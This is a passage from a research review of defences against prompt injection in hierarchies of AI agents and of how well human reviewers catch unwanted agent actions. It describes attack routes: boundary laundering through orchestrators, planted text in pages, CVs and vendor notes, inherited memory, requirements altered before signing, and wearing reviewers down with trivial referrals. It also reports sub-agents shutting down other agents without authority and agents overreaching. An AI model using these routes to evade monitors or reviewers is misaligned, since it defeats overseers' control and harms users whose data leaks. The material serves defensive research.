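### What MultiAgentDojo measured

To test the design, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo into MultiAgentDojo, a benchmark for hierarchies of agents. They kept its 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals but divided the tools in each task group among two to four sub-agents under an orchestrator. The office group, for instance, has separate agents for email, the calendar and files. The change did not make the tasks harder. Without CaMeL, the five models they tested completed 71.7% of the tasks on average, compared with 71.0% on the original benchmark.

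Each model faced 949 cases with planted instructions in each of three settings. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

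Nearly all of the improvement came from putting CaMeL in each agent. Multi-CaMeL stopped about nine more attacks, five on GPT-4.1 and four on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that all of them used boundary laundering, which supports their explanation of the weakness. These attacks are too few to show how often laundering would succeed in practice.

It probably understates the danger, because the attacks came from a fixed set that was not designed to exploit laundering. An attacker who understood the weakness would target tasks in which the orchestrator passes on what it has read. Even a low success rate can matter in regular use. *OMNI-LEAK* estimates that a rate of one in 500 could leak sensitive data within five days at a company of 100 people, which corresponds to one exposed request per employee per day.

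Another limit of the benchmark is that GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any defence, so its scores cannot show that either version of CaMeL helps. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading this as immunity, citing the public competition described earlier, in which attackers successfully attacked every model. The average of 12.9% comes almost entirely from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For a strong model, the case for multi-CaMeL therefore rests on its design, and a convincing test would need attacks that succeed against the undefended model.

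### What the separation costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured usefulness on MultiAgentDojo and AssetOpsBench. In AssetOpsBench, an orchestrator and four specialised sub-agents handle questions about industrial equipment, such as which sensors can reveal an overheating compressor, and a language model grades the answers. The team removed 29 of its 141 tasks because the required data did not exist. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with no attack present.

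| Model | AssetOpsBench: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4 | 67.0 | 67.9 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2 | 64.3 | 48.2 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9 | 55.4 | 50.9 | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3 | 20.5 | 26.8 | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 |

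On AssetOpsBench, CaMeL in each agent lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe this additional loss as modest, but the average includes a loss of 16.1 points for GPT-4.1 and a gain of 6.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite that may well be due to chance. On MultiAgentDojo, the additional loss averaged 8.7 points, and the total loss with multi-CaMeL compared with no CaMeL averaged 32.2.

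The stronger models lost less. On MultiAgentDojo, GPT-5.5 dropped from 86.6% to 66.0%, while GPT-4.1 dropped from 78.4% to 24.7%. Claude Fable 5's low scores are partly due to refusals, perhaps because it identified the benchmark as a test of attacks. On the 45 tasks left after excluding refusals, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version. This is the best evidence that capable models can work within the protocol, though the sample is small.

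Most of the lost tasks failed because a CaMeL agent has to commit to a plan before seeing any data, which is also a limitation when the agent works alone. The hierarchy added another difficulty because sub-agents that could not find data for the requested machine or dates sometimes returned data for similar ones. The orchestrator's program had no step to detect the substitution, so it continued with the wrong data.

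A published example shows that a secure run can still do the task badly. The user asks for feedback on two people's websites, one of which contains a planted instruction to send a link to somebody else. With CaMeL in each agent, the Gemini 2.5 Pro orchestrator pasted the page into its instruction to the Slack agent, which followed the planted text. The multi-CaMeL run faced a different planted instruction and was safe. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the task as completed, but the orchestrator's planner had written the feedback before the system fetched the pages, and it praised the "clean design" of a site that contained two short sentences besides the attack.

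### Routes other than the instruction

Multi-CaMeL protects the message from parent to child, and the proof assumes that agents communicate only through calls and answers. Many real systems have other connections, such as a memory that several agents write to, or a history of earlier conversations that can include untrusted text. Peters-Gill and colleagues think the protocol could extend to a child with several parents if each new parent started a fresh conversation. For agents that talk as equals or through shared storage, they propose, without proof, the principle that information must never become more trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

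*When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) demonstrates one of these other routes in OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent framework. When an agent in such a framework starts a sub-agent, the sub-agent can inherit some or all of its parent's memory. Any planted text in the inherited memory reaches the sub-agent too, even if the parent's instruction contains none of it. Cai and colleagues also found that sub-agents could use resources outside their roles, work from outdated memory, and shut down other agents without authority. They reproduced the problems with models from five other vendors, which indicates that the fault lies in the framework. To address the inheritance problem, they propose giving each sub-agent only the part of the memory that its role requires.

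*APPA* (2026) lets a child agent inherit a copy of its parent's transcript along with the parent's current security label, so untrusted text remains untrusted in the copy. The parent's label stays the same if it discards the child, but becomes the stricter combination of the two agents' labels if the child returns a value. An agent can therefore have a child examine a suspicious file without losing access to its own tools, as long as it doesn't accept an untrusted result. Approvals do not pass in either direction, so a child cannot use a permission that the parent obtained for something else.

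*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) also uses labels, but to give sub-agents more freedom. Unlike the quarantined model in the dual-LLM pattern, a sub-agent can read untrusted data and still call tools, though its labels restrict which calls it can make after that. The outer agent never sees the untrusted text and can still send the user's message.

### What signed messages prove

Some designs use digital signatures to protect messages between agents. Software computes a signature from the message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm which sender produced the message and that nobody has changed it since.

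A valid signature does not prove that a message is safe. In the example with Julie, the orchestrator's instruction to the notification agent contained the planted text, but the orchestrator's signature on it would still have been valid. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) makes the same point about authenticated messages in general. It recommends labeling content with its verified source and keeping the label when the content enters an agent's memory or contributes to a new result.

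*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) reports much more favourable results for a set of defences that includes signing. The test system analyses financial filings with six agents: an orchestrator and agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and the final output. The attacker controls content that at least one agent processes but does not control the agents. The paper lists 14 attack routes: three through the user's input, four through tool results, four through messages between agents and three that disrupt how the orchestrator coordinates the work.

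They tested four defences:

- Every message carries a signature and a record of which agents contributed to it, and the receiver sets unsigned messages aside.
- A filter at each agent's boundary checks the format and length of messages and uses a small classifier to look for instructions.
- Software gives each agent only the tools that its role needs.
- A monitor flags unusual communication, such as a message to an unexpected recipient.

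The table gives the attack success rates they report. The baseline has only written rules in the agents' prompts.

| Defence | User input (3 routes) | Tool results (4) | Messages between agents (4) | Orchestrator (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Boundary filter | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
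| Monitor | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy state that the four defences together reduced the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. The first number follows from the table if each group counts in proportion to its number of routes:

(3 × 19 + 4 × 43 + 4 × 31 + 3 × 28) / 14 = 31.2%

The same calculation for the last row gives a different result from theirs:

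(3 × 3.8 + 4 × 4.6 + 4 × 1.2 + 3 × 3.4) / 14 = 3.2%

The discrepancy makes the defences look slightly worse than the table does, so it is not a sign of exaggeration. Paul and Nandy used 50 attack texts for each route, so a group of three routes has 150 attempts and a group of four has 200, but none of the four rates in the last row matches a whole number of successes. For example, 1.2% of 200 attempts is 2.4. They may have averaged or weighted the results in a way that the paper does not describe, but readers cannot reproduce the total or its parts from what was published.

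The result for signing is also hard to explain. Paul and Nandy credit signatures with stopping three of the four message routes because planted instructions cannot forge a signature. In one of those three, however, a hijacked agent puts the attacker's instructions into its own reply, which would carry a genuine signature. In the fourth route, an agent sends so much text that it pushes the receiver's rules out of view. This worked 28% of the time at baseline. If signing had stopped the other three routes completely but left this one unchanged, the success rate across all four would be 7%, well above the reported 2.8%.

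The attacks may also have been easier to stop than a real attacker's. Paul and Nandy revised failed attack texts to get past the rules in the agents' prompts, but they did not adapt them to the four defences. They acknowledge that they used a fixed set of attacks and that adaptive attackers may do better. The models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, date from 2024. Their workshop paper gives no task-completion rate, but it gives a false-alarm rate of 2.3% for the boundary filter's classifier. If that rate applies independently to each of the 15 messages in their typical workflow, about 30% of harmless workflows would trigger at least one false alarm.

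Of the four defences, limiting each agent's tools gives the clearest guarantee, because a hijacked agent cannot call a tool the software does not give it. However, it is also the least sufficient on its own, as attacks through tool results still succeeded 34% of the time, presumably by misusing tools the agent was allowed to use.

### Attacks before and after signing

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, tested separately what signing stops and what it misses. In their system, an orchestrator reads a request, such as one about access rights or payments, and lists each mandatory requirement as an exact quotation with a rule that software can check. The software signs the list. Two workers then make proposals, and a merging agent combines them into a decision. Before the decision takes effect, the software verifies the signature and checks the decision against every rule.

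One attack altered a requirement after the software had signed the list. Another added one line to the text the orchestrator read before writing the list. The table gives the share of runs in which the system carried out a decision that broke one of the user's original requirements.

| Model | No attack | Altered after signing | Injected before signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 0% | 37.5% |
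| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 0% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 0% | 97.2% |

With signatures, the software rejected the altered lists, as intended, but it completed no tasks in those runs, so an attacker who can change messages can still halt the work. Without signatures, the same alteration led to violations in 79.2%, 50.0% and 91.7% of runs, because the software enforced the attacker's version of the rule.

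When the attack came before signing, every violation involved a list that was already wrong when the software signed it. The models are small and the attacks used three fixed templates, so the rates may not hold for stronger systems. But no signature scheme could have prevented these violations, because the signature covered whatever list the orchestrator had written.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues also compared the software check with a check by a model. On Qwen3-8B, in runs where the attacker had left the signed list alone, the software flagged 78.7% of the merging agent's first decisions that broke a requirement, while a model given the same information flagged 59.0%. In a version without signatures, a checking model gave little protection against altered requirements on the other two models. On gpt-oss-20b, 83.3% of decisions were unsafe with or without it. Like the software in that version,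 the checking model compared the decision with the attacker's requirements.

The team then designed checks to run before signing. These separate what the user wrote from text that came from elsewhere and look for requirements missing from the list. Applied to the recorded runs, the checks blocked every harmful decision caused by the injected line, but they also refused 45.8%, 11.1% and 22.2% of harmless requests on the three models. The checks used word lists that drew on the attack templates, so the blocking result is a best case.

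### Evidence for what an agent claims

An agent's message may also contain claims the receiver cannot check, for instance that the tests passed or that a manager approved a refund. Ghosh (2026) observes in *PCM* that a signature adds little here because the sender is the party in doubt. A hijacked agent can still sign a false claim.

PCM (Proof-Carrying Messages) requires evidence from a source the sending agent does not control. A separate service records the agent's tool calls and people's approvals in a log that the agent cannot write to. When the agent makes a claim, it attaches the relevant records, and the receiver's software classifies the claim as proven, unproven or failed. A claim that rests only on the agent's own report never counts as proven. To request a payment, the agent must also show a chain of permissions that starts with a person's recorded approval, and each step can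 only narrow what that person allowed.

Such evidence could settle some of the cases behind Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's impossibility argument, but only if the service recorded the event. For example, it could show whether the head of department approved the refund.

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages, 712 of which contained a false claim. Agent2Agent, Google's standard for communication between agents, accepted all 712 in its plain form because it has no means of checking claims. PCM accepted 10. In each of those, the sender cited a real test pass that was out of date, because the code had since changed and the tests had failed. Ghosh wrote both the protocol and the benchmark, and the benchmark tests whether false claims are accepted, not whether planted text can take over an agent. PCM also depends on the logging service being trustworthy, and a hijacked agent can still request anything its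 permissions allow.

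## How much does the human reviewer at the top catch?

In the reference system, a person decides on every proposal that the checking model refers, and on every payment, deletion or message to an outsider. In three studies from 2026, people asked to approve unwanted actions stopped between 14% and 76% of them. The lowest figure comes from a long run of command approval prompts in a coding tool, and the highest from an interface designed to show an action's consequences.

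Reviewers fail for at least three reasons. They may see so many approval prompts that they stop reading them, a prompt may leave out a fact they need, or they may trust the agent too much to look closely. These problems need different remedies. Showing fewer prompts, for instance, will help a reviewer who has stopped reading them, but not one whose prompt leaves out a necessary fact.

### Too many prompts

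Anthropic published a controlled study in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment and approved or rejected the agent's commands. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. Claude Code's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

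The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve after approving so many requests. But fatigue is only part of the explanation, since the testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early on.

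According to Anthropic's counts, the testers would have stopped 6 commands that the classifier allowed. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers rejected 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only six (5.2%) of the 116 that it let through. Their misses therefore seem to overlap with the classifier's, as two checking models' misses do, although six rejections are too few to measure the overlap well. A person who saw only a few referred commands might also read each one more carefully than these testers did.

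One reason to be cautious about this result is that Anthropic sells the classifier that did better. The testers also had nothing real at stake, so they may have been less careful than developers are with their own code. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for either the testers or the classifier in this study, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The dangerous command appeared only in the text of the prompt, so the study didn't test whether people notice that an agent has been hijacked.

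In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are safe and a careful reader would also approve nearly all of them. The stronger evidence against relying on human review is that many users have turned prompts off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either run Claude Code with permission checks bypassed or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, where commands run without human approval.

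Anthropic also compared real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that used manual approval with those that used auto mode. A model graded how severe any harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sample contained only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had opted in to data use, so these percentages don't apply to Claude Code sessions in general. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

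Studies of code review cover a longer period. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that people who repeatedly review code written by AI agents leave fewer comments as they gain experience, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports that the approval rate of 400 repeat reviewers rose gradually from 30.5% to 36.6% between the earlier and later parts of their histories.

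Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most, by 0.48 per review, while those with stable rates commented about as much as before. *Habituation at the Gate* interprets this as declining effort. But reviewers whose agents had started writing better code would also have approved more and commented less, and the data can't fully separate the two explanations.

An attacker could also cause fatigue on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work from Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or give them harmless-looking summaries. In the reference system, an attacker could plant text that makes the worker produce dozens of trivial referrals, so that the reviewer is tired by the time the harmful one arrives.

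Over months, reviewing may also weaken the skills it requires. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that as industrial automation takes over more of a job, the operator gets less practice and loses track of the details, but still has to step in when something unusual happens. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this argument to people who supervise AI agents. It is a position paper that relies mainly on research into other kinds of automation, so it gives a reason to expect supervisors' skills to decline but doesn't measure by how much.

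### Too little information in each prompt

A rested and suspicious reviewer can still approve an attack if the approval prompt doesn't contain the evidence against it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give an example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and tells it that the outside auditor should get "summary totals only". The agent reads planted instructions in a vendor's note and copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

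The request looks normal because the user wanted the auditor to receive a file, the agent is allowed to send email, and the filename is ordinary. The action is forbidden only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by relating the proposed action to earlier events. A local violation, such as a payment to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the proposal itself.

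They tested four ways of presenting such requests on 80 volunteers, 20 per interface. Every participant made 12 decisions, and half of the proposals broke the user's instructions. The second and third interfaces in the table each added information to the one before. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but put the user's instruction at the top and connected the relevant earlier steps to the pending action in a single statement.

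| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe proposals approved | Legitimate proposals approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instruction and a log of all steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

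For report.csv, the last interface showed the reviewer that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and that sending it would transfer it to the auditor. It didn't label this as a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare the information with the instruction.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising the information better was associated with a further drop in unsafe approvals of 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so the study can't establish that the new arrangement reduces them. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 with the log and 7 of 30 with the new interface.

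*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.

The study by Hossain and colleagues probably overstates how much reviewers would catch at work, because half of the proposals were violations. Someone who sees an attack once a year has much less reason to look for one. The better interfaces also took about twice as long to read as the short description. In the earlier example of the office assistant, reviewing 21 referrals a day at 33 seconds each would take about 12 minutes. Reviewing all 1,001 proposals at that rate would take more than nine hours.

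### How a monitor can trace a file's ancestry

The interface is only useful if the system knows where report.csv came from, and a hijacked agent can't be relied on to tell it. Hossain and colleagues therefore built a monitor that keeps its own record:

1. A recorder outside the agent logs every tool call, with its actual arguments and effects.
2. When the agent writes a file, the monitor gives the new file the ancestry of every input that went into it. Renaming the file or copying it again doesn't remove that ancestry.
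3. Before a consequential action, the monitor works out the combined effect of the action and the earlier steps, and compares it with the user's instruction. It answers "allowed", "violation" or, if its records are incomplete, "unknown".

If L(z) stands for the ancestry of a file z, and the agent made a new file z′ from the inputs z₁ to zₖ, then the rule in step 2 is

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ).

The new file's ancestry includes at least everything in the ancestries of its inputs. This rule is deliberately cautious, since it keeps an input in the record even if none of its text ended up in the file. The record resembles the labels in CaMeL and FIDES, but a person can also read it as evidence.

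The monitor can't decide the invoice case from the file's ancestry alone, because a file of correct totals also descends from the raw rows. Its records therefore also show whether the agent copied data or derived something new from it, and the monitor checks "summary totals only" against that history.

In a separate test without human reviewers, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 actions that broke the user's instructions, missed 7 and answered "unknown" for 6. It raised 5 false alarms on 120 legitimate actions. It found 86.2% of the cumulative violations. That share fell to 60.0% when the researchers removed the links between files, and to 20.0% when they removed the entire record of earlier steps.

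The monitor can also act as a gate, a code-enforced tier that blocks violations and unknown cases. With the gate, an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B carried out forbidden actions in 6 of 120 malicious runs, compared with 52 without it. The agent completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks, down from 104. The tests used small models and a fixed set of attacks. A simple adaptive strategy, which the researchers prepared in advance, lowered detection of cumulative violations to 75.0%. When the recorder missed some events, detection fell to 63.8%, and the gate blocked so many unclear cases that the agent completed only 76.7% of harmless tasks.

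Even a well-informed approval helps only if the software then executes the action the person approved, and in some systems it can execute a different one.

### Misplaced trust in the agent

Reviewers in the studies so far knew their job was to approve or reject actions, but most people who use an agent are thinking about the task they gave it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) examined in *Are You Sure?* whether such people notice that an attacker has turned the agent against them. They gave each of 303 participants three of nine realistic tasks, such as choosing the best job candidate or replying to email. In every task, an attack had already corrupted the agent. In the hiring task, for example, a hidden note in a CV changed the agent's ranking of the candidates.

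Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning: a disclaimer at the start, a small reminder beside every answer, or an alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output was suspicious. Afterwards, the researchers asked in neutral terms whether anything had seemed unusual.

The paper's best-known result is that only 8.6% of participants perceived the attacks. That figure includes everyone who answered "yes" or "unsure" when asked about anything unusual. Only 2.7% of participants, roughly a third of that group, correctly identified the attacks, meaning they could also describe what had happened.

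Both figures come from the group that saw only the opening disclaimer, although the abstract and conclusion present them as results for all participants. In the group with interrupting alerts, 25.0% noticed something and 17.2% identified the attack. Overall, the paper reports that 14.1% noticed something.

The size of each group is unclear. The description of the method gives 101, 103 and 99 people, but the results list 183, 60 and 60. Only the second set reproduces the overall rate:

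(183 × 8.6 + 60 × 20.0 + 60 × 25.0) / 303 = 14.1%

The 20.0% is the rate for the group with constant reminders. With 60 people in each group, the gap between reminders and alerts is about three people, too small to show which works better. Elsewhere, the paper counts 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having perceived an attack, perhaps because that count includes anyone who noticed at least one of their three attacks. These discrepancies don't change the main finding that most people noticed nothing.

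The alerts also had an advantage they wouldn't have in practice, because they appeared when the output was suspicious, which assumes that something has already detected the attack. Even then, three quarters of the participants reported nothing unusual. Alerts helped most when the result was easy to check. They raised the share of participants who noticed a problem from 6.3% to 40% for a cover letter, but only from 7.9% to 15% for a travel booking in which the agent had inflated a competitor's price, where people would have had to look up the prices themselves.

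Warnings could also backfire. Participants who saw reminders or alerts and still missed the attack often said they trusted the system more afterwards, because they took the warnings as a sign that it was well protected. Participants' confidence in their ability to spot problems had no detectable relationship with whether they did. Li and colleagues argue that technical experts are more vulnerable than other users, but the evidence is weak. In the disclaimer group, 6.8% of experts and 9.6% of others noticed something, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

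In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how reviewers handle defects that nothing warns them about. They gave 36 participants six short Python tasks to do with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 cases with usable results. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

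In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the mandatory test, but often it could not have revealed the problem. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when adding up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work would probably show nothing wrong. Testing a charge with an equal refund would expose the error, because the total should be zero. Participants produced evidence of this kind in 35 cases, but in 5 of those they didn't recognise what it meant.

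A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed half of the hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but 1 in 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The defects were ordinary bugs, not changes planted by an attacker. A reviewer would have the same difficulty finding a planted change, and the attacker would try to hide it.

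Experienced developers use similar shortcuts at work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, including 12 from the researchers' own company. The developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. Because agent-written code is hard to review, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. This is a reasonable way to save time if mistakes are accidental, but an attacker can aim for changes that the tests don't cover.

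Human supervision helps in some settings. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, had 22 people complete web tasks alone and while supervising OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a browser. The websites contained 16 manipulative designs, such as boxes ticked in advance. People avoided 10 of the designs more often when supervising than when working alone, and 2 less often. Everyone avoided the other 4 in both conditions. Avoidance of pre-ticked boxes and similar defaults rose from 33.3% when working alone to 80.0% when supervising.

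The participants often achieved this by stopping the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, even if they hadn't identified the trick. But they followed the agent's path so closely that they noticed less of the page around it. The study compared people with and without an agent, so it shows that the pair can do better than a person alone, but not how much the person added to the agent. Participants also watched recordings, which gave them more time to think than a live agent might.

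### Rules that users write in advance

People who make poor decisions in the middle of a task might do better by deciding beforehand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people without a professional software background. They all supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant proposed 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

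One group approved or rejected each action. In a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model refers some | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
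| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreaching actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The rules blocked the least. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than approval of every action and 14.5 points less than model review, though the second difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves during the task. They approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead in this group, participants had explicitly approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

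It is unclear why this group approved more of the same actions than the others did. People may have felt protected by having written rules, but the study didn't test that. This group also saw only the actions for which they had chosen "ask", so the approval rates aren't strictly comparable. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, regardless of how well they were protected.

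In the model review condition, the model referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, so a person approved every one that got through. The condition doesn't show how well a model would do if it could block actions itself. Participants in that group saw 10 prompts instead of 18 but didn't block more of the overreaching actions, so fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions. However, 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, and Anthropic's testers did worst after 50.

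The agent in Yan's study overreached because it was too eager, with no attacker involved, and some of its proposals may have been welcome. Among participants who saw its proposal to call the airport and confirm the flight, 88% of those who had to approve every action agreed to it, as did everyone in the rules group. An attacker's proposals would usually be more harmful, but the attacker would also try to make them look like this one.

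### Plans and single steps

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. One explanation is that people read plans because they arrive at a natural pause and concern something the user cares about. But users may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, and Anthropic doesn't report how often they catch a harmful step.

Interviews suggest that plan review can become routine too. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed 10 software practitioners, mostly from large companies. Six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or passed through the review, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One had learned from repeated confirmations to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". *WAYPOINT* also cites HULA, a system whose generated plans engineers approved 82% of the time, about twenty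 points above the approval rate among Claude Code's users.

Felder and colleagues built a system that divides a plan into parts the reviewer can question or edit, and compared it with the plan modes of Claude Code and Codex in a test with 16 developers. With the new system, participants commented more on what the software should do and how to verify it, and felt more in control, but took longer. The study didn't test whether they would find a malicious step. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of 248 people using agents for everyday tasks such as booking flights, warns that plausible plans can lead users to misjudge how far to trust an agent.

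Plan review also comes too early to catch many injections. In the invoice example, a reviewer would have approved a harmless plan before the agent read the planted note. An analysis of 16,991 runs by programming agents, cited by Felder and colleagues, found that agents often departed from their plans even without an attacker. Approving a plan therefore offers little protection unless software makes the agent follow it, as CaMeL's interpreter does.

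Step review happens at the right time but usually shows the reviewer too little. A person who approves sending report.csv sees the harmful step but not the earlier step that made it harmful. Step review therefore needs software that records where the data came from, and plan review needs software that enforces the plan.

### Which review designs the evidence favours

The results support giving people fewer decisions and more evidence for each. Major vendors already combine several levels of review. OpenAI's Operator has three, according to the Singapore Consensus. Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Microsoft has argued that agents should refer only uncertain or higher-impact actions to people. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review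 high-stakes changes to production systems.

Software should decide whatever it can before asking a person. In Yan's study, every proposal to read private information was overreach. A "never" rule would have blocked all of them without stopping any useful work, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it. An interface could make such choices easier by showing examples of the prompts an "ask" rule will produce, or by offering narrower rules. After several approvals, for instance, it could suggest allowing messages to one recipient while still asking about new ones.

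The office assistant's reviewer would then receive mainly cases that the software couldn't resolve. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the monitor's "unknown" cases to a person, with a note of the missing evidence, so that the gate doesn't have to block them all. Each request should show the user's original instruction, the exact action and the origin of any attached data. It should also include facts that software can look up, such as a supplier's account number, because the study by Li and colleagues suggests that warnings help little when people have to find the evidence themselves.

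Reviewers may also need practice. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. They aimed their checks better rather than checking more often, though some of the gain may have come from familiarity with the tasks. Li and colleagues propose training with simulated attacks, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and adding deliberate pauses at important decisions. A company could combine these ideas by sending its reviewers harmless test attacks and telling them afterwards whether they had caught them. The tests would have to be frequent if the effect of a visible failure fades as quickly as it seems to.

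These studies tested the parts of such a design separately, mostly in sessions of under an hour. In the best human result, people stopped 76% of unsafe proposals, but half the requests they saw contained a violation. Only one of the 21 referrals in the office assistant's day is malicious, and attacks would be far rarer in most real offices. A reviewer there could correctly approve every request for months. In several of these studies, repeatedly being right to approve made people stop checking.

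## How do tiered designs compare with autonomous agents?

In a tiered design, a checking model adds delay, and a human reviewer has to stop other work to read each request. Whether a tier is worth the delay or interruption depends on how much more often attacks succeed against the same agent without review.

A fair comparison holds four things fixed:

- The model. Some models resist planted text far better than others, so a tiered system built on a strong model may look safe only because of the model.
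- The tools. An agent that cannot send email cannot leak data by email, with or without a reviewer.
- The tasks. Both systems should attempt the same legitimate work, and the test should record how much of it they finish.
- The attacker's effort. Reusing the same planted text isn't enough. Text written for an unreviewed agent makes no attempt to get past a reviewer, so each design should face attacks developed against it, with the same time and feedback.

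### Claude Code and Codex with and without a reviewer

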